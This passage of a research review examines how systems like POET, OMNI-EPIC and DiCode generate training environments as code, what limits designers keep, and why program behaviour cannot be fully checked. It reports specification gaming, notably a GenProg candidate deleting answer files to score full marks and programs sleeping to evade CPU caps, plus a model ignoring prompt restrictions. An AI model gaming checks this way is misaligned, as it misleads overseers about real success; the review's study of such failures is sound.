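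3. A language model translates the proposal into Python. The `reset` function builds the bridge and puts the agent at one end. The `step` function moves the segments and applies the agent's action. The `reward` function gives points for progress across the bridge, and `terminated` ends the attempt if the agent falls off.
4. If the code doesn't compile, the system sends the error messages back to the model for repair, up to five times. After that it drops the task and asks for another.
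5. A language model compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly different. The system discards any task that isn't.
6. An agent trains on the task by reinforcement learning. Each task has its own agent, which starts from the policy that solved the most similar earlier task.
7. A success check decides whether the agent has done what the description asked. If it has, the task joins the archive as a success. If not, the environment generator may simplify the world or change the reward, and training starts again. After a set number of failures, the task enters the archive as a failed one.

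Faldor and colleagues retrieve similar tasks when looking for new ones so that the model can build on what the agents have already learned. They rely on the later judgement of interestingness to remove near-copies. That judgement is necessary because a language can describe endless learnable tasks that teach nothing new, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different positions.

The language model also writes the success check as code. Faldor and colleagues had hoped to use a model that watches the agent instead, but such models were too inaccurate in early tests. The check can be simpler than the reward. For "run forward", it only has to test whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward might encourage speed and a regular gait to help the robot learn. In a user study, people agreed with the checks 72.7% of the time.

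#### A long run without training

Training an agent on every task is slow, so Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 iterations assuming success on every task. They left out tasks whose code didn't run. The remaining tasks formed several loose groups, including kicking balls at goals, delivering objects to containers, crossing platforms and rough ground, and retrieving things. The worlds varied within a group. For example, one retrieval task took place outdoors, another in connected rooms and a third on two levels joined by a ramp.

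None of the starting tasks had moving objects, yet many of the tasks the language model generated in a single run included moving platforms, or buttons and levers to operate. This is a wider range than POET could ever produce. But no agents were trained in the run, so it didn't test whether the rewards were sensible or whether an agent could complete the tasks.

#### Short runs with training

Five shorter runs included the training. In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in detail, agents learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the system rejected one more as uninteresting. The archive influenced later tasks. After agents had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both, and an agent learned that too. An agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, and later platform tasks left out the pushing. When another agent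 failed on terrain with obstacles, the system produced a similar course with fewer obstacles.

These numbers are small, and the successes count only if the generated success checks were right. Still, the results show the whole cycle working with real agents, including the difficulty adjustment, which the run of 200 iterations couldn't test.

#### Removing the archive and the judgement of interestingness

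Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with one version without the archive and another without the request for interesting tasks or the filter for them. To measure variety, they converted each task's description and code into a list of numbers with a text-embedding model, reduced the lists to two dimensions and counted how many cells of a grid the tasks occupied. The full system filled significantly more cells than either alternative. It also did better on a stricter form of ANNECS, the count of novel environments created and solved, that includes only tasks a language model judges interesting.

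Both measures have weaknesses. The variety measure compares text, so two programs that look different but require the same behaviour can land in different cells. It was also tested with only three runs per version. An exact form of the statistical test cannot give a p-value below 0.05 with so few runs, so the reported significance (p < 0.05) must depend on an approximation or on more finely divided data. The stricter ANNECS used five runs, which is enough for the test, but it partly favours the full system by design. It rewards what a language model finds interesting, so it tends to favour a generator that uses a language model to filter for interest. The direction of both results is plausible, but their exact size is less reliable.

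#### Why it is not yet Darwin complete

Faldor and colleagues say that OMNI-EPIC is not yet Darwin complete, mainly because it generates code for only one simulator, PyBullet. PyBullet has no built-in water, so a swimming world would need generated code that imitates water. The trained agent was a small wheeled robot with six possible actions. It received camera images and joint readings, so it could not hear a sound even if a generated program calculated one.

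They propose removing the restriction by letting the system write any code. It could then download, install and modify existing simulators, or write a new one from scratch. The system would no longer depend on PyBullet, but cost and search would still limit it. They acknowledge that using this freedom well would require more capable language models.

### What Dreaming in Code adds

OMNI-EPIC trains a separate agent for every task, and Faldor and colleagues did not test whether what the agents learned carries over to other tasks. DiCode, the system from *Dreaming in Code* (February 2026), trains a single agent to play one difficult game, so it can be used to test whether code-written environments improve an agent's performance on a task the designers chose in advance.

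The generator builds on environments that the agent completes at least half the time, provided the agent still mostly fails any later versions of them. In one case, an early environment helped the agent make iron armour by placing workstations and materials nearby. Once the agent did well, the language model wrote a version without this help and with a longer list of goals. Later environments added more monsters, and still later ones required the agent to descend to the game's second dungeon floor.

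#### What the generated code may alter

For example, one of the four environment programs that Mitsides and colleagues wrote by hand to start the process sets the goal of collecting coal. The agent starts with a wooden pickaxe and sword, and five blocks of coal and three cows are placed four to eight tiles away. Hunger, thirst and tiredness build up at half the normal speed, and hostile creatures appear at a fifth of the normal rate.

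The code has the most freedom over the starting state. It can use loops, conditions and random draws to place any mixture of blocks, creatures and resources, and it can give the agent any equipment. It has much less control over the rules. In the published interface, it can change the rules only through twelve numbers, such as multipliers for monsters' health and damage, the age at which plants ripen and the number of kills needed to open the next floor. This part of a DiCode program is a parameter list much like POET's, except that the interface sets default values but no maximums.

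The reward keeps the game's usual points and adds a bonus for reaching the environment's goal. The bonus is

B = max(d, 2R),

where R is the agent's average score on the real game in the previous training cycle and d is a fixed minimum. If the agent averages 40 points, reaching the goal earns it at least 80. Without the bonus, agents collected the game's easy early rewards and ignored the goal. The language model then couldn't tell an environment that was too hard from one whose goal the agent was neglecting.

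#### Results and ablations

Averaged over eight training runs, DiCode scored 48.55, about 17% higher than an agent that played only the ordinary game. Three established curriculum methods, which could choose only between random seeds for the terrain, did no better than ordinary play.

The differences were larger in the later stages of the game than on average. DiCode's agents made iron armour in 47% of attempts, against 15% for the best alternative, and reached the second dungeon floor in 32%, against 9%. They defeated two advanced enemies, the gnome warrior and the gnome archer, in 15% and 11% of attempts, while no other method's agents defeated either.

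Mitsides and colleagues then removed or weakened one part of the system at a time:

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full system, 235-billion-parameter language model | 48.55 |
| Earlier environments picked at random | 46.44 |
| 80-billion-parameter language model | 45.88 |
| 30-billion-parameter language model | 44.38 |
| Language model sets only the goal | 42.82 |
| No generated environments | 41.59 |
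| No feedback on the agent's progress | 41.12 |

The goal-only version is the most informative about encodings because it isolates the effect of what the code can alter, which the comparison between POET and Enhanced POET could not do. It used the same algorithm and language model as the full system but could not change the starting state or the mechanics. The full system gained 6.96 points over ordinary play, while the goal-only version gained 1.23, so more than four-fifths of the improvement depended on being able to change the starting state and mechanics.

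This supports wider encodings, though not necessarily code. Mitsides and colleagues did not test a long menu of options with the same control over equipment, creatures and mechanics, and such a menu might have done nearly as well.

The results for the smaller language models support the point about search. All three models wrote for the same interface with the same instructions, so they could reach the same set of environments, yet the score was more than four points lower with the smallest model than with the largest. Picking earlier environments at random lowered the average score by only about two points, but success against the gnome warrior fell to 0.6% and against the archer to 0.1%. The generator could still have written environments that teach those fights, but it apparently needed the right starting point to produce useful ones.

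DiCode is further from Darwin completeness than OMNI-EPIC because all the environments it writes run on one game's engine. Mitsides and colleagues note that their system can configure that world but can't invent new physical laws. Because of this limit, the designers know that every environment follows the game's basic mechanics, and they can measure progress on a game they did not generate.

### Code-written environments for language models

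By 2026, it had become common to train language-model agents in environments written in code. These agents mostly work through text and software, so their environments don't need to simulate physics. A typical environment consists of a database, tools that read or change it, and a program that checks the final result. *Skill2Env* (2026), which generates environments from descriptions of skills, calls executable environments an important component of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on text.

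A generator can write environments in a Turing-complete language and still stay close to familiar material. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) surveys how researchers produce these environments. Some methods wrap existing tasks in code. SWE-Gym, for instance, turns reported problems from 11 Python projects into environments where an agent can edit and run the software. Others make simplified copies of real systems, as VeriEnv does with websites. The freest methods invent an environment with little or no source material. The survey describes a steady movement towards this last approach, but its table of representative systems lists 24 that start from existing tasks and only about ten that start from nothing.

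The number of environments has grown quickly. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, list EnvScaler with 191 environments, RLVE with 400, Agent World Model with more than 1,000 and daVinci-Env with more than 45,000, built from over 10,000 software projects. With daVinci-Env, each doubling of the number of environments added about the same number of points to scores on a test of repairing real software. Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that such gains level off quickly if the environments are too alike, the same weakness that the 6 × 10⁴⁷ mazes illustrated.

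Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, show how routine the process had become by October 2026. They took 557 widely used online tool services as topics. For each one, an agent with search and browsing tools assembled a database, and a coding agent wrote tools and tests for it. They kept only the tools that compiled, passed the tests, changed the database in permitted ways and allowed a program to verify the result. With 60 tasks per topic, this gave 33,420 tasks. All of this was preparation for studying how to teach agents to recover when tools fail. For the reinforcement learning stage, they reused tasks from EnvScaler.

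Language models can also simulate an environment by predicting what a tool or web page would return. This avoids having to program the environment, but the model can produce false feedback, as Dong and colleagues note. Code gives results that researchers can reproduce and test. It suits worlds with fixed rules, such as games and software tools, but Li, Wang and colleagues consider it unsuitable where events depend on everyday common sense or on the enormous variety of real websites. Turing completeness doesn't remove this limit, because someone still has to write the rules. A Python environment could call a language model to play a customer, for example, but the customer's behaviour would then come from the model's weights rather than the code.

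Even for worlds that code describes well, there is no general test of whether a generated environment is correct. Agent World Model checks the state of a database before and after each action, while other systems use unit tests or check whether a program exits without an error. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that none of these methods transfers easily to another domain. Li, Jin and colleagues add that researchers have focused much more on measuring whether environments work than on whether they are diverse, suitably difficult and realistic.

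## Which limits a designer sets, and which survive the move to code

A generator that writes code still works within limits that people chose. OMNI-EPIC is limited to the PyBullet simulator, and DiCode to the Craftax game engine. A designer bound is a limit on generated tasks that results from a designer's choice. Examples include POET's maximum stump height and the instruction in OMNI-EPIC's prompt about what the language model should not propose. These two bounds differ greatly in strength and apply to different things.

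### Four things a designer may want to limit

- What a task contains. A POET course can have stumps up to 5 units high, but it can't have a door.
- What a task rewards. Every POET course gives points for moving forward. In OMNI-EPIC, the language model writes a new reward for each task.
- What running the task can do to the host computer, the real machine that runs the simulation. POET's decoder reads a few numbers and draws some ground. A Python program can also delete files, use the network or fill the memory.
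- What the agent learns from the task. Designers usually care about this most, but no encoding sets it directly. Training produces the agent's behaviour, and very different behaviours can earn the same score.

A limit on one of these can leave another unrestricted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such cases from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One concerns GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. Researchers scored each candidate program by how closely its output matched the correct answers, which they kept in text files. One candidate deleted the files, so the scoring code had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate full marks.

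The researchers had fixed the reward but not restricted what a candidate could do to the computer. GenProg generated candidate solutions rather than environments, but an environment written in Python can delete files just as easily.

### Hard and soft limits

A hard limit makes a task impossible to produce, while a soft limit leaves it possible but unlikely to be produced or to pass a filter.

The difference grows with the number of proposals. If a generator has probability q of proposing a certain task each time, and the proposals are independent, the chance that the task appears at least once in n proposals is

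1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Under a hard limit, a task has no chance of being proposed, however many proposals are made. If a soft limit lowers the chance to one in 10,000 per proposal, the task has a 2% chance of appearing at least once in 200 proposals, the length of OMNI-EPIC's long run. In 45,000 proposals, about the number of environments in daVinci-Env, the chance is 99%.

Training can also raise q. Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, trained one language model to propose mathematics problems and another to solve them. For each batch of problems, they blocked a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens, the words and word fragments it writes with. They point out that a blocked token has a probability of exactly zero, so training can't weaken the limit. If they had only made the token less likely, a large enough reward for using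 it could have cancelled the effect.

Dineen and colleagues' method strictly blocks tokens but rules out hardly any kind of problem, because a blocked token may return in the next batch and the proposer can often phrase the same problem in other words. They compare the method to the rules of a game such as Go, which fix the legal moves, but those rules exclude certain moves permanently. A designer who wants to exclude a kind of task needs a strict limit on the tasks themselves.

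Designers set some limits on purpose and others by accident. POET's limits were mostly accidental. Clune describes its obstacle courses as a first demonstration that turned out to be too simple to produce much diversity. He later suggested deliberately restricting generated worlds to realistic physics, partly because the skills agents learned would be more relevant to the real world and easier for people to understand.

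### The argument that fixed parameters were an accidental safeguard

If POET's designers limited its tasks unintentionally, those limits may also have provided some protection they hadn't planned. No paper seems to make this argument in full, so what follows is a reconstruction. The closest source is *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (Lehman, 2019), which discusses negative side effects, the damage an agent causes on the way to its goal. The standard example is a robot that knocks over a vase while crossing a room.

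Lehman observes that simulated worlds for evolving robots usually contain only walls and the objects the task needs, such as a light switch. Researchers keep them bare because richer worlds are harder to model and take more computing power, and the added detail is often irrelevant to the question under study. Side effects are then "often impossible by definition", because the world contains no other objects, such as a vase, for the robot to break.

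Lehman is writing about what an agent can damage, not about what a generator can propose. Extended to generators, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The designer knows every kind of task in advance, because the parameters list everything that can vary.
2. One reward, written by a person, covers all the tasks.
3. The decoder can do nothing except build these environments.
4. So the generator can't propose a task of a kind that the designer did not foresee.

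A designer who switches to program code can no longer rely on any of the three premises. If this argument is right, the field lost a protection without anyone deciding to, because nobody had thought of it as one.

#### Does the designer know every kind of task?

Designers can describe in advance the environments that POET can generate, and the same is true of the mazes of Dennis and colleagues. They can describe Enhanced POET's environments in less detail, because nobody can list the landscapes its networks will generate, but each is still a line of ground for the same walker to cross.

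The premise fails for some other fixed encodings. A string of bits sent to a universal interpreter is also a list of parameters, and it can describe tasks that nobody has thought of. Competition between agents also weakens the premise. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). They describe competing agents as continually creating new tasks for each other. The reward for hiding never changed, but once the seekers learned to climb ramps, the hiders had a new problem that no designer had written.

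#### Does one human-written reward cover them all?

This is true of POET and the mazes only because their designers kept the reward out of the parameters. In Legg and Veness's test, a single bit could reverse the sign of every reward.

A hand-written reward can also work badly on some of the tasks it covers. POET's reward, for example, led walkers to freeze in front of difficult obstacles. The advantage of a single reward is that people can study it once and correct it for every task. With OMNI-EPIC, they would have to read a new reward function for each task.

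#### Can the decoder do nothing else?

POET's terrain routine only draws terrain, and the maximum for each parameter limits how much work it does. Without such maximums, even a plain number can crash the program that reads it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe a 1997 student competition in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student's entry, an evolved neural network that could output very large coordinates, began to win many games by placing a mark extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed.

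The network had output only the coordinates of a legal move. A terrain generator with no maximum course length could cause the same failure. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the decoder and the permitted ranges as well as on the use of numbers.

#### What the argument establishes

The three premises hold for POET and the mazes, so no run of POET could have proposed a task about stealing a password. The word "accidental" also fits POET, but not the whole field, because Schmidhuber was already warning in 2011 against running a fully general task inventor on networked computers.

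But the argument applies only to the tasks, not to how agents solve them. To protect against unwanted behaviour, a designer would also have to assume that agents solve foreseen tasks in foreseen ways. Researchers had evidence against this assumption long before generators wrote code.

### Unintended solutions in fixed worlds

Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the designer wanted. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe how Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump. Krcah first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. Some produced tall towers that scored well without moving, because their centre of gravity was already high.

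Krcah then changed the score to measure how high above the ground a creature raised the block that had started lowest, so a motionless tower would earn nothing. Some of the new creatures were very tall, with a heavy "head" on a long thin pole, and scored almost ten times higher than before. Instead of jumping, they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground at the start of the test and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air.

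Krcah kept the same task and the same simple world, and wrote both scoring rules by hand. The search varied the creature's body and movements, and under both rules it produced creatures that scored without jumping.

In Baker and colleagues' hide-and-seek, the designers also fixed the agents' bodies. One to three hiders and one to three seekers played among walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Hiders earned 1 point at each step if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The agents received nothing for using objects, but the strategies developed as follows:

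- After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them in place.
- After another 75 million, seekers pushed ramps up to the shelters and climbed in.
- About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there before the seekers could move.

Baker and colleagues expected progress to end there. But after 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let agents propel themselves without touching the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it moved the box too. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could use one.

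Box surfing arose in an existing kind of task, because the designers had written a movement rule without foreseeing its consequences. They had also tried to limit behaviour directly, with a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square. This is a soft limit because it discourages leaving but does not prevent it. They may have added the penalty because of another exploit they observed, in which hiders ran away from the environment behind a shield of boxes.

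In both experiments, the limit held for tasks but failed for behaviour. It was still useful because the creatures and the seekers could not affect anything outside the simulation. Lehman notes that researchers can correct a reward many times in such a closed world without danger or much cost. A simple world also puts a rough ceiling on skills. Baker and colleagues call the strategy space of their game "inherently bounded" and doubt that it contains more than the six stages they saw, though they had earlier misjudged where the ceiling was.

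### What still limits a generator that writes code

OMNI-EPIC is a useful case because Faldor and colleagues published its prompts, settings and many of the programs it generated. The table classifies its remaining limits, plus the execution sandbox such a system would normally need.

| Limit | In OMNI-EPIC | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | PyBullet | Hard for the engine's built-in physics, soft for effects that code can imitate |
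| Base class | A supplied template that every environment program extends | Hard for the functions it must have, soft for what they do |
| Body and actions | A wheeled robot with six actions | Hard |
| Prompt | No lifting, no mazes, no harm to people, rewards from −10 to 10 | Soft |
| Examples | Five sample environments and up to ten archived tasks | Soft |
| Language model's habits | Claude 3 Opus proposes the tasks and writes the programs | Soft |
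| Filters | The code must run, and GPT-4o must find the task interesting | Hard for broken code, soft for the judgement |
| Execution sandbox | The published method mentions none | Hard if present and free of flaws |
| Compute | Two million training steps per task | Hard for training time, soft for what the system proposes |

#### The simulator, the base class and the body

The published program "Construction Site Cleanup" shows how far generated code can depart from the simulator's physics. At every step, the program places a bulldozer at the next point on a curve, and PyBullet doesn't calculate the forces on it. The same method could make one wall drift through another. PyBullet's limits therefore apply more to what the language model can leave to the simulator than to what it can depict.

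The base class similarly requires an environment program to have functions such as `reset` and `step`, without which training can't begin, but the program defines what they do. DiCode, by Mitsides and colleagues, takes the same approach. Each generated class must extend a supplied one and define how to build the world, and a class without that definition produces an error.

The robot's body is a firmer limit. The agent's network has six outputs, for moving forward or back, turning either way, jumping and doing nothing. A generated program could change what happens when the robot jumps, but the network has no output for a seventh action. Faldor and colleagues also trained a four-legged robot with eight continuous motor commands, but they made that change themselves.

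#### The prompt and the examples

In the prompt for proposing tasks, Faldor and colleagues explain that the robot can push objects but can't grab, carry or stack them, and tell the model not to suggest tasks that need these skills. Yet "Construction Site Cleanup" has the robot pick up bricks, metal scraps and planks and carry them one at a time to the right bins. It also gives 100 points for finishing, although the prompt for writing code sets a range of −10 to 10 for rewards. If the published prompts are the ones used for that run, the model followed neither instruction.

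The proposal included lifting debris despite the instruction against it, but the robot's body still made lifting impossible. The program counts a piece as "picked up" when the robot touches it, so in practice the task is to push debris into bins. Another proposal, about search and rescue, gets around the same restriction by having the robot attach a "virtual tether" to a box that represents a person and lead it out of a building.

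The prompt for proposing tasks also includes an instruction that designs do no harm to humans and fit human values. No later step enforces this. The prompt for the model that judges tasks covers novelty, creativity, fun, difficulty and usefulness, but not harm. This hardly matters for a small simulated robot, but it would matter for a system that could generate any kind of task.

Soft limits can still have large effects. Agents learned 16 tasks in the full system's detailed run, but 7 when the language model saw no failed tasks, 5 when the system picked its examples from the archive at random, and none when the prompt didn't mention learnability. These comparisons appear to use one run per version, and they measure whether tasks suited the agent rather than whether the model obeyed a prohibition.

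The effect of the starting tasks is less clear. Faldor and colleagues argue that they matter little, because repeated runs produced quite different environments. But all of those runs began with the same three tasks (crossing a bridge, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal), so the differences show that chance affects a run but leave open what would happen with other starting tasks.

#### Compute and the sandbox

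Training an agent on one OMNI-EPIC task takes about an hour on two graphics cards and 32 processor cores. The generator can propose a task that would need a week of training, but the agent will fail it. Limited compute therefore affects what agents learn more than what the generator can propose.

Designers also have to choose the right quantity to limit. In another GenProg project, researchers capped the processor time a program could use, and GenProg evolved programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

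A sandbox protects the host computer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the most common kind, a container, which keeps a program and its files separate from the rest of the machine. The system starts a new container for each attempt, runs the code inside it and then destroys the container. The designer can block network access, file writes and new processes.

Designers differ in how much they block. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), the models can run any command in their container, install tools and use the network, and the container's isolation protects the host. But even the strictest sandbox doesn't restrict a task's content or reward. A program can simulate a bank robbery and give points for it without touching a file outside its container.

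### Letting the system write its own simulator

Faldor and colleagues propose letting OMNI-EPIC install, modify or write simulators. This would remove PyBullet as a limit, and probably the supplied base class too, because that class is written for PyBullet and one robot. A new simulator would still need an agreed way to exchange observations, actions and rewards with the learning algorithm.

If a new simulator could come with its own robot body, the body and its six actions would no longer be fixed either. Each task has its own agent, so the system could give each agent a different network, but it would then lose much of the benefit of starting from an earlier agent. Agents that started from an earlier one had a median success rate of 63.2%, against 36.8% for agents trained from scratch.

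The prompt, the examples, the model's tendencies and the judgement of interestingness would all remain as soft limits. Compute would also remain a limit, and it would matter more for a slow simulator. The sandbox would be the firmest limit left, but the proposal makes a strict sandbox harder to keep, because downloading a simulator needs a network connection, and installing it means writing files and usually starting other programs. A designer could offer approved simulators inside a closed container, but that would bring back a fixed list of choices.

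Other generators already work without a fixed physics simulator. In *EnvScaler* (2026), a language model plans an environment's state, rules and tools, then writes them as a single Python class. In *PlayTrain* (2026), a language model writes whole JavaScript games, and the same automatic check tests whether an agent can train on each one. Every game in the experiments passed at the first attempt, but a game that passes can still differ from the intended design, and people may notice the difference only when they play it.

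A designer can also allow free code while keeping a hard limit on what it can do, as Radji and colleagues do with their CHIP-8 games. The machine's small memory and screen limit every program, regardless of the prompt. Designers therefore lose hard limits on content by choosing a general-purpose machine to run the code, not by using code as such.

### Has the bound gone, or has it moved?

Code may remove the designer's bound, since OMNI-EPIC has no hard limit that excludes any kind of goal or reward, apart from what the robot's body makes impossible. Alternatively, the bound may move from the encoding to the language model and the sandbox. In that case, the model could write any environment but in practice would write familiar ones, and the sandbox would contain any damage.

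The second reading depends on how narrow the model's proposals are. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics problems, which are easier to generate and compare than whole environments, and it shows strong narrowing. Dineen and colleagues used R-Zero, a system that rewards a proposer most for problems on which the solver's answers are evenly split. When no tokens were blocked, the proposer settled on a few question templates, and nearly all this narrowing happened between the first and second of five training rounds. Standard measures of varied wording didn't detect the narrowing.

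Blocking 25% of tokens kept the problems more varied. It also raised the larger solver's average score on six mathematics tests from 39.4% to 43.8%. The smaller solver's score fell from 38.3% to 36.5% with 25% of tokens blocked, but rose to 39.3% with 15% blocked.

Mishra (2026), in *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, describes the same pattern and tries a different remedy. R-Zero already penalises repeated wording within a batch, but a proposer can avoid the penalty by rephrasing the same kind of problem. Mishra sorted about 12,500 existing problems into 128 groups by meaning and gave the proposer a bonus for writing problems in neglected groups. The reward is

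r = g(p) × (1 + 5e^(−n/m)),

where p is the solver's success rate, n is a running count of recent problems in the group and m is the average count across groups. The factor g(p) is 1 when p is 0.75 and falls to 0 when a problem is too easy or too hard. At p = 0.75, a problem in an empty group earns 6, and one in a group with an average count earns about 2.8. Mishra's solver scored higher than R-Zero's, by 3.98 points on one competition test and 3.68 on another.

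The remedy also adds a soft limit. A new kind of problem still goes into the nearest of the 128 groups, so the bonus rewards the proposer for covering known mathematics but not for going beyond it.

Asking for variety in the prompt seems to work poorly. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a model wrote 6,400 arithmetic problems in advance, with instructions to range from easy to hard. These were less varied than problems written one at a time by a proposer that kept training. This seems to conflict with Dineen and colleagues' finding that proposers narrow as they train. But the comparison changed two things, because the model wrote the advance problems in groups of 16 and did not train between them. The result therefore supports the claim about prompts better than a general claim that training keeps proposals varied.

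There is less evidence outside mathematics. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) argues that proposers tend to generate tidy, familiar tasks and neglect rare but demanding ones, such as those that depend on a subtle metaphor. OMNI-EPIC's published tasks include two that are nearly identical. In both, the robot pushes a 2-metre, 5-kilogram cube into a target zone with a 3-metre radius on a 50-metre square. The pair is weak evidence of repetition, because the system allows second attempts and one task may have been generated after the agent failed the other. The system also produced tasks with moving platforms and drawbridges from starting tasks that had neither.

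Narrowness also depends on which model the designer picks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares versions of a language model given different post-training. The two versions trained on example answers lost variety at different stages, depending partly on the data. One of them lost 78% of its variety on a set of questions where people's values differ. The study measured answers, not proposed tasks, but a designer who switches models could easily change the range of tasks without meaning to.

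Language models do limit what generators propose, and much of the remaining control lies there, as the second reading holds. A good sandbox can replace the protection that a simple decoder gave the host computer. For content and rewards, however, the designer loses a limit that anyone could read from a table and has to rely on a tendency that researchers must measure. That tendency may not exclude the tasks the designer most wants to avoid, since a very repetitive proposer can still repeat harmful ones.

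The tendency is also less dependable when the proposer is learning. OMNI-EPIC's language models don't train during a run, so their tendencies change only with the examples they are given. R-Zero's proposer does train, and Dineen and colleagues found that it settled on templates that reliably made the solver give wrong or inconsistent answers. The reward determined what the proposals narrowed to, so training was changing the original tendencies a designer might have relied on.

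## What can no longer be checked when tasks are programs

If a designer wants no gap in a POET course to be wider than 10 units, the generator has to compare one number in the course's encoding with 10. This check works for every course the generator proposes, because the decoder uses that number only to draw gaps.

Simple encodings also make some harder checks easy. Whether a maze can be solved depends on all its blocks together, but a program can find out by starting at the agent's tile and spreading to each open neighbour until it reaches the goal or runs out of tiles. The result is always right, and with at most 169 tiles, the program finishes almost at once. POET's encoding is simple too, but checking that its values are within range doesn't show whether a walker can cross the course.

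When the environment is a program, the designer has to ask what the program will do. It may behave differently on the thousandth step than on the first, or change its behavior only after the agent does something unusual.

### Rice's theorem

A semantic property of a program concerns what it does when it runs, such as whether it ever gives points for hitting a person, while a syntactic property concerns its text, such as whether it contains a certain command. By Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, no algorithm can correctly decide a semantic property for every program in a Turing-complete language, unless all programs have the property or none does.

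The proof works by showing that a perfect checker could also tell whether any program ever stops, which Turing proved impossible. Suppose a designer had a checker that always correctly answered the question "Does this environment ever give points for hitting a person?" Take any program *a* and build an environment with no time limit that works as follows:

1. At each time step, it runs *a* for one more step.
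2. While *a* is still running, it gives points only for reaching a goal.
3. Once *a* has finished, it gives points for hitting a person.

An environment can run a program *a* and reward hitting people only if *a* eventually stops. A checker that could tell whether any given environment rewards hitting people could therefore tell whether any given program ever stops. No program can do that for every program, so no such checker can exist. The same argument works for other behaviours the designer is worried about.

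*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper that must decide whether to let a program run. One example is a short program that searches the even numbers greater than 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists. Certifying this program as safe would therefore prove the conjecture.

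Pérez-Acle also proves that bad behaviour is easier to confirm than good behaviour. Someone who watches for long enough will catch any forbidden act that occurs, but no set of rules that relies on finite, checkable evidence can prove every safe program safe. For a requirement such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", such rules can confirm neither all cases of compliance nor all violations.

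A designer has similar difficulty checking whether a task can be solved from every starting position when the number of positions is unlimited. Solving it from one position doesn't show that it can be solved from another, and a search that has failed so far may only need more time.

### What designers can still check

Although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that it doesn't prevent designers from checking particular programs. A person who reads a short environment program can often see exactly what it rewards. Designers can also write environments in a restricted language, for which such questions may be decidable, though *The Two Boundaries* (2026) notes that this reduces expressiveness.

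Training attempts also have a time limit. If the designer asks only about the first T steps, a checker can find the answer by running the program for that long. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must use nearly all of that time on some programs.

An environment is harder to check than a program that runs by itself because what happens in it depends on the agent's choices. OMNI-EPIC's robot has six possible actions, so 40 decisions allow 6⁴⁰, or about 10³¹, different sequences. In a maze, many sequences end on the same tile, so the checker can treat them as one. Positions in a physics simulation rarely repeat exactly, so in practice designers test a small sample of what an agent might do.

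The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. With limited memory, a checker could in principle go through every pattern of bits the memory can hold, but there are usually too many to do this in practice. Even the 4 kilobytes of memory in the small CHIP-8 games machine can hold 2³²⁷⁶⁸, or about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴, different patterns.

Being able to throw tasks away helps a designer much more. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper doesn't need a correct verdict on every program if it has a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. A designer has to allow hardly any training tasks. Generators already discard many candidates, and a designer could also reject every program whose behaviour is unclear, though this would probably favour simple programs.

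The theorem also describes the worst case. Nothing obvious would lead a language model writing a game about tidying up to produce a reward whose fault can't be found without solving an open problem in number theory. Ordinary mistakes often show up when someone reads the code or runs it a few times. But if the proposer is trained with a reward for each task that passes the checks, training could favour faults that the checks miss.

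### Construction Site Cleanup

Faults in generated tasks fall into three groups, and a check that finds one may miss the others:

- A broken task doesn't run properly or has no solution.
- A mis-specified task runs and has a solution, but its reward or success check accepts something other than what the description asks for.
- A faithful but undesirable task matches its description, but the designer would not want an agent to learn it.

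Faldor and colleagues print the full code for "Construction Site Cleanup", a task that is mis-specified. It comes from the long OMNI-EPIC run in which no agents trained, so its faults are visible in the code but not in any agent's behavior.

According to the description, the robot must sort 15 pieces of debris into three bins, avoid two moving vehicles and return to its starting point within ten minutes. The code tests for something easier:

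| Description | Code |
|---|---|
| Pick up each piece | The robot touches the piece, which sets a "picked" flag and earns 1 point |
| Carry one piece at a time | There is no limit, so all 15 pieces can have the flag at once |
| Place the piece in the correct bin | A "picked" piece touches the correct bin, which sets a "placed" flag and earns 10 points |
| Finish with every piece in its bin and the robot back at the start | All 15 "placed" flags are set and the robot is within 1 metre of its starting point, which earns 100 points |

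The bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. The robot only has to nudge a brick against the side of the right block. It could then knock the brick away and the brick would still count as placed, because the program never clears a "placed" flag during an attempt.

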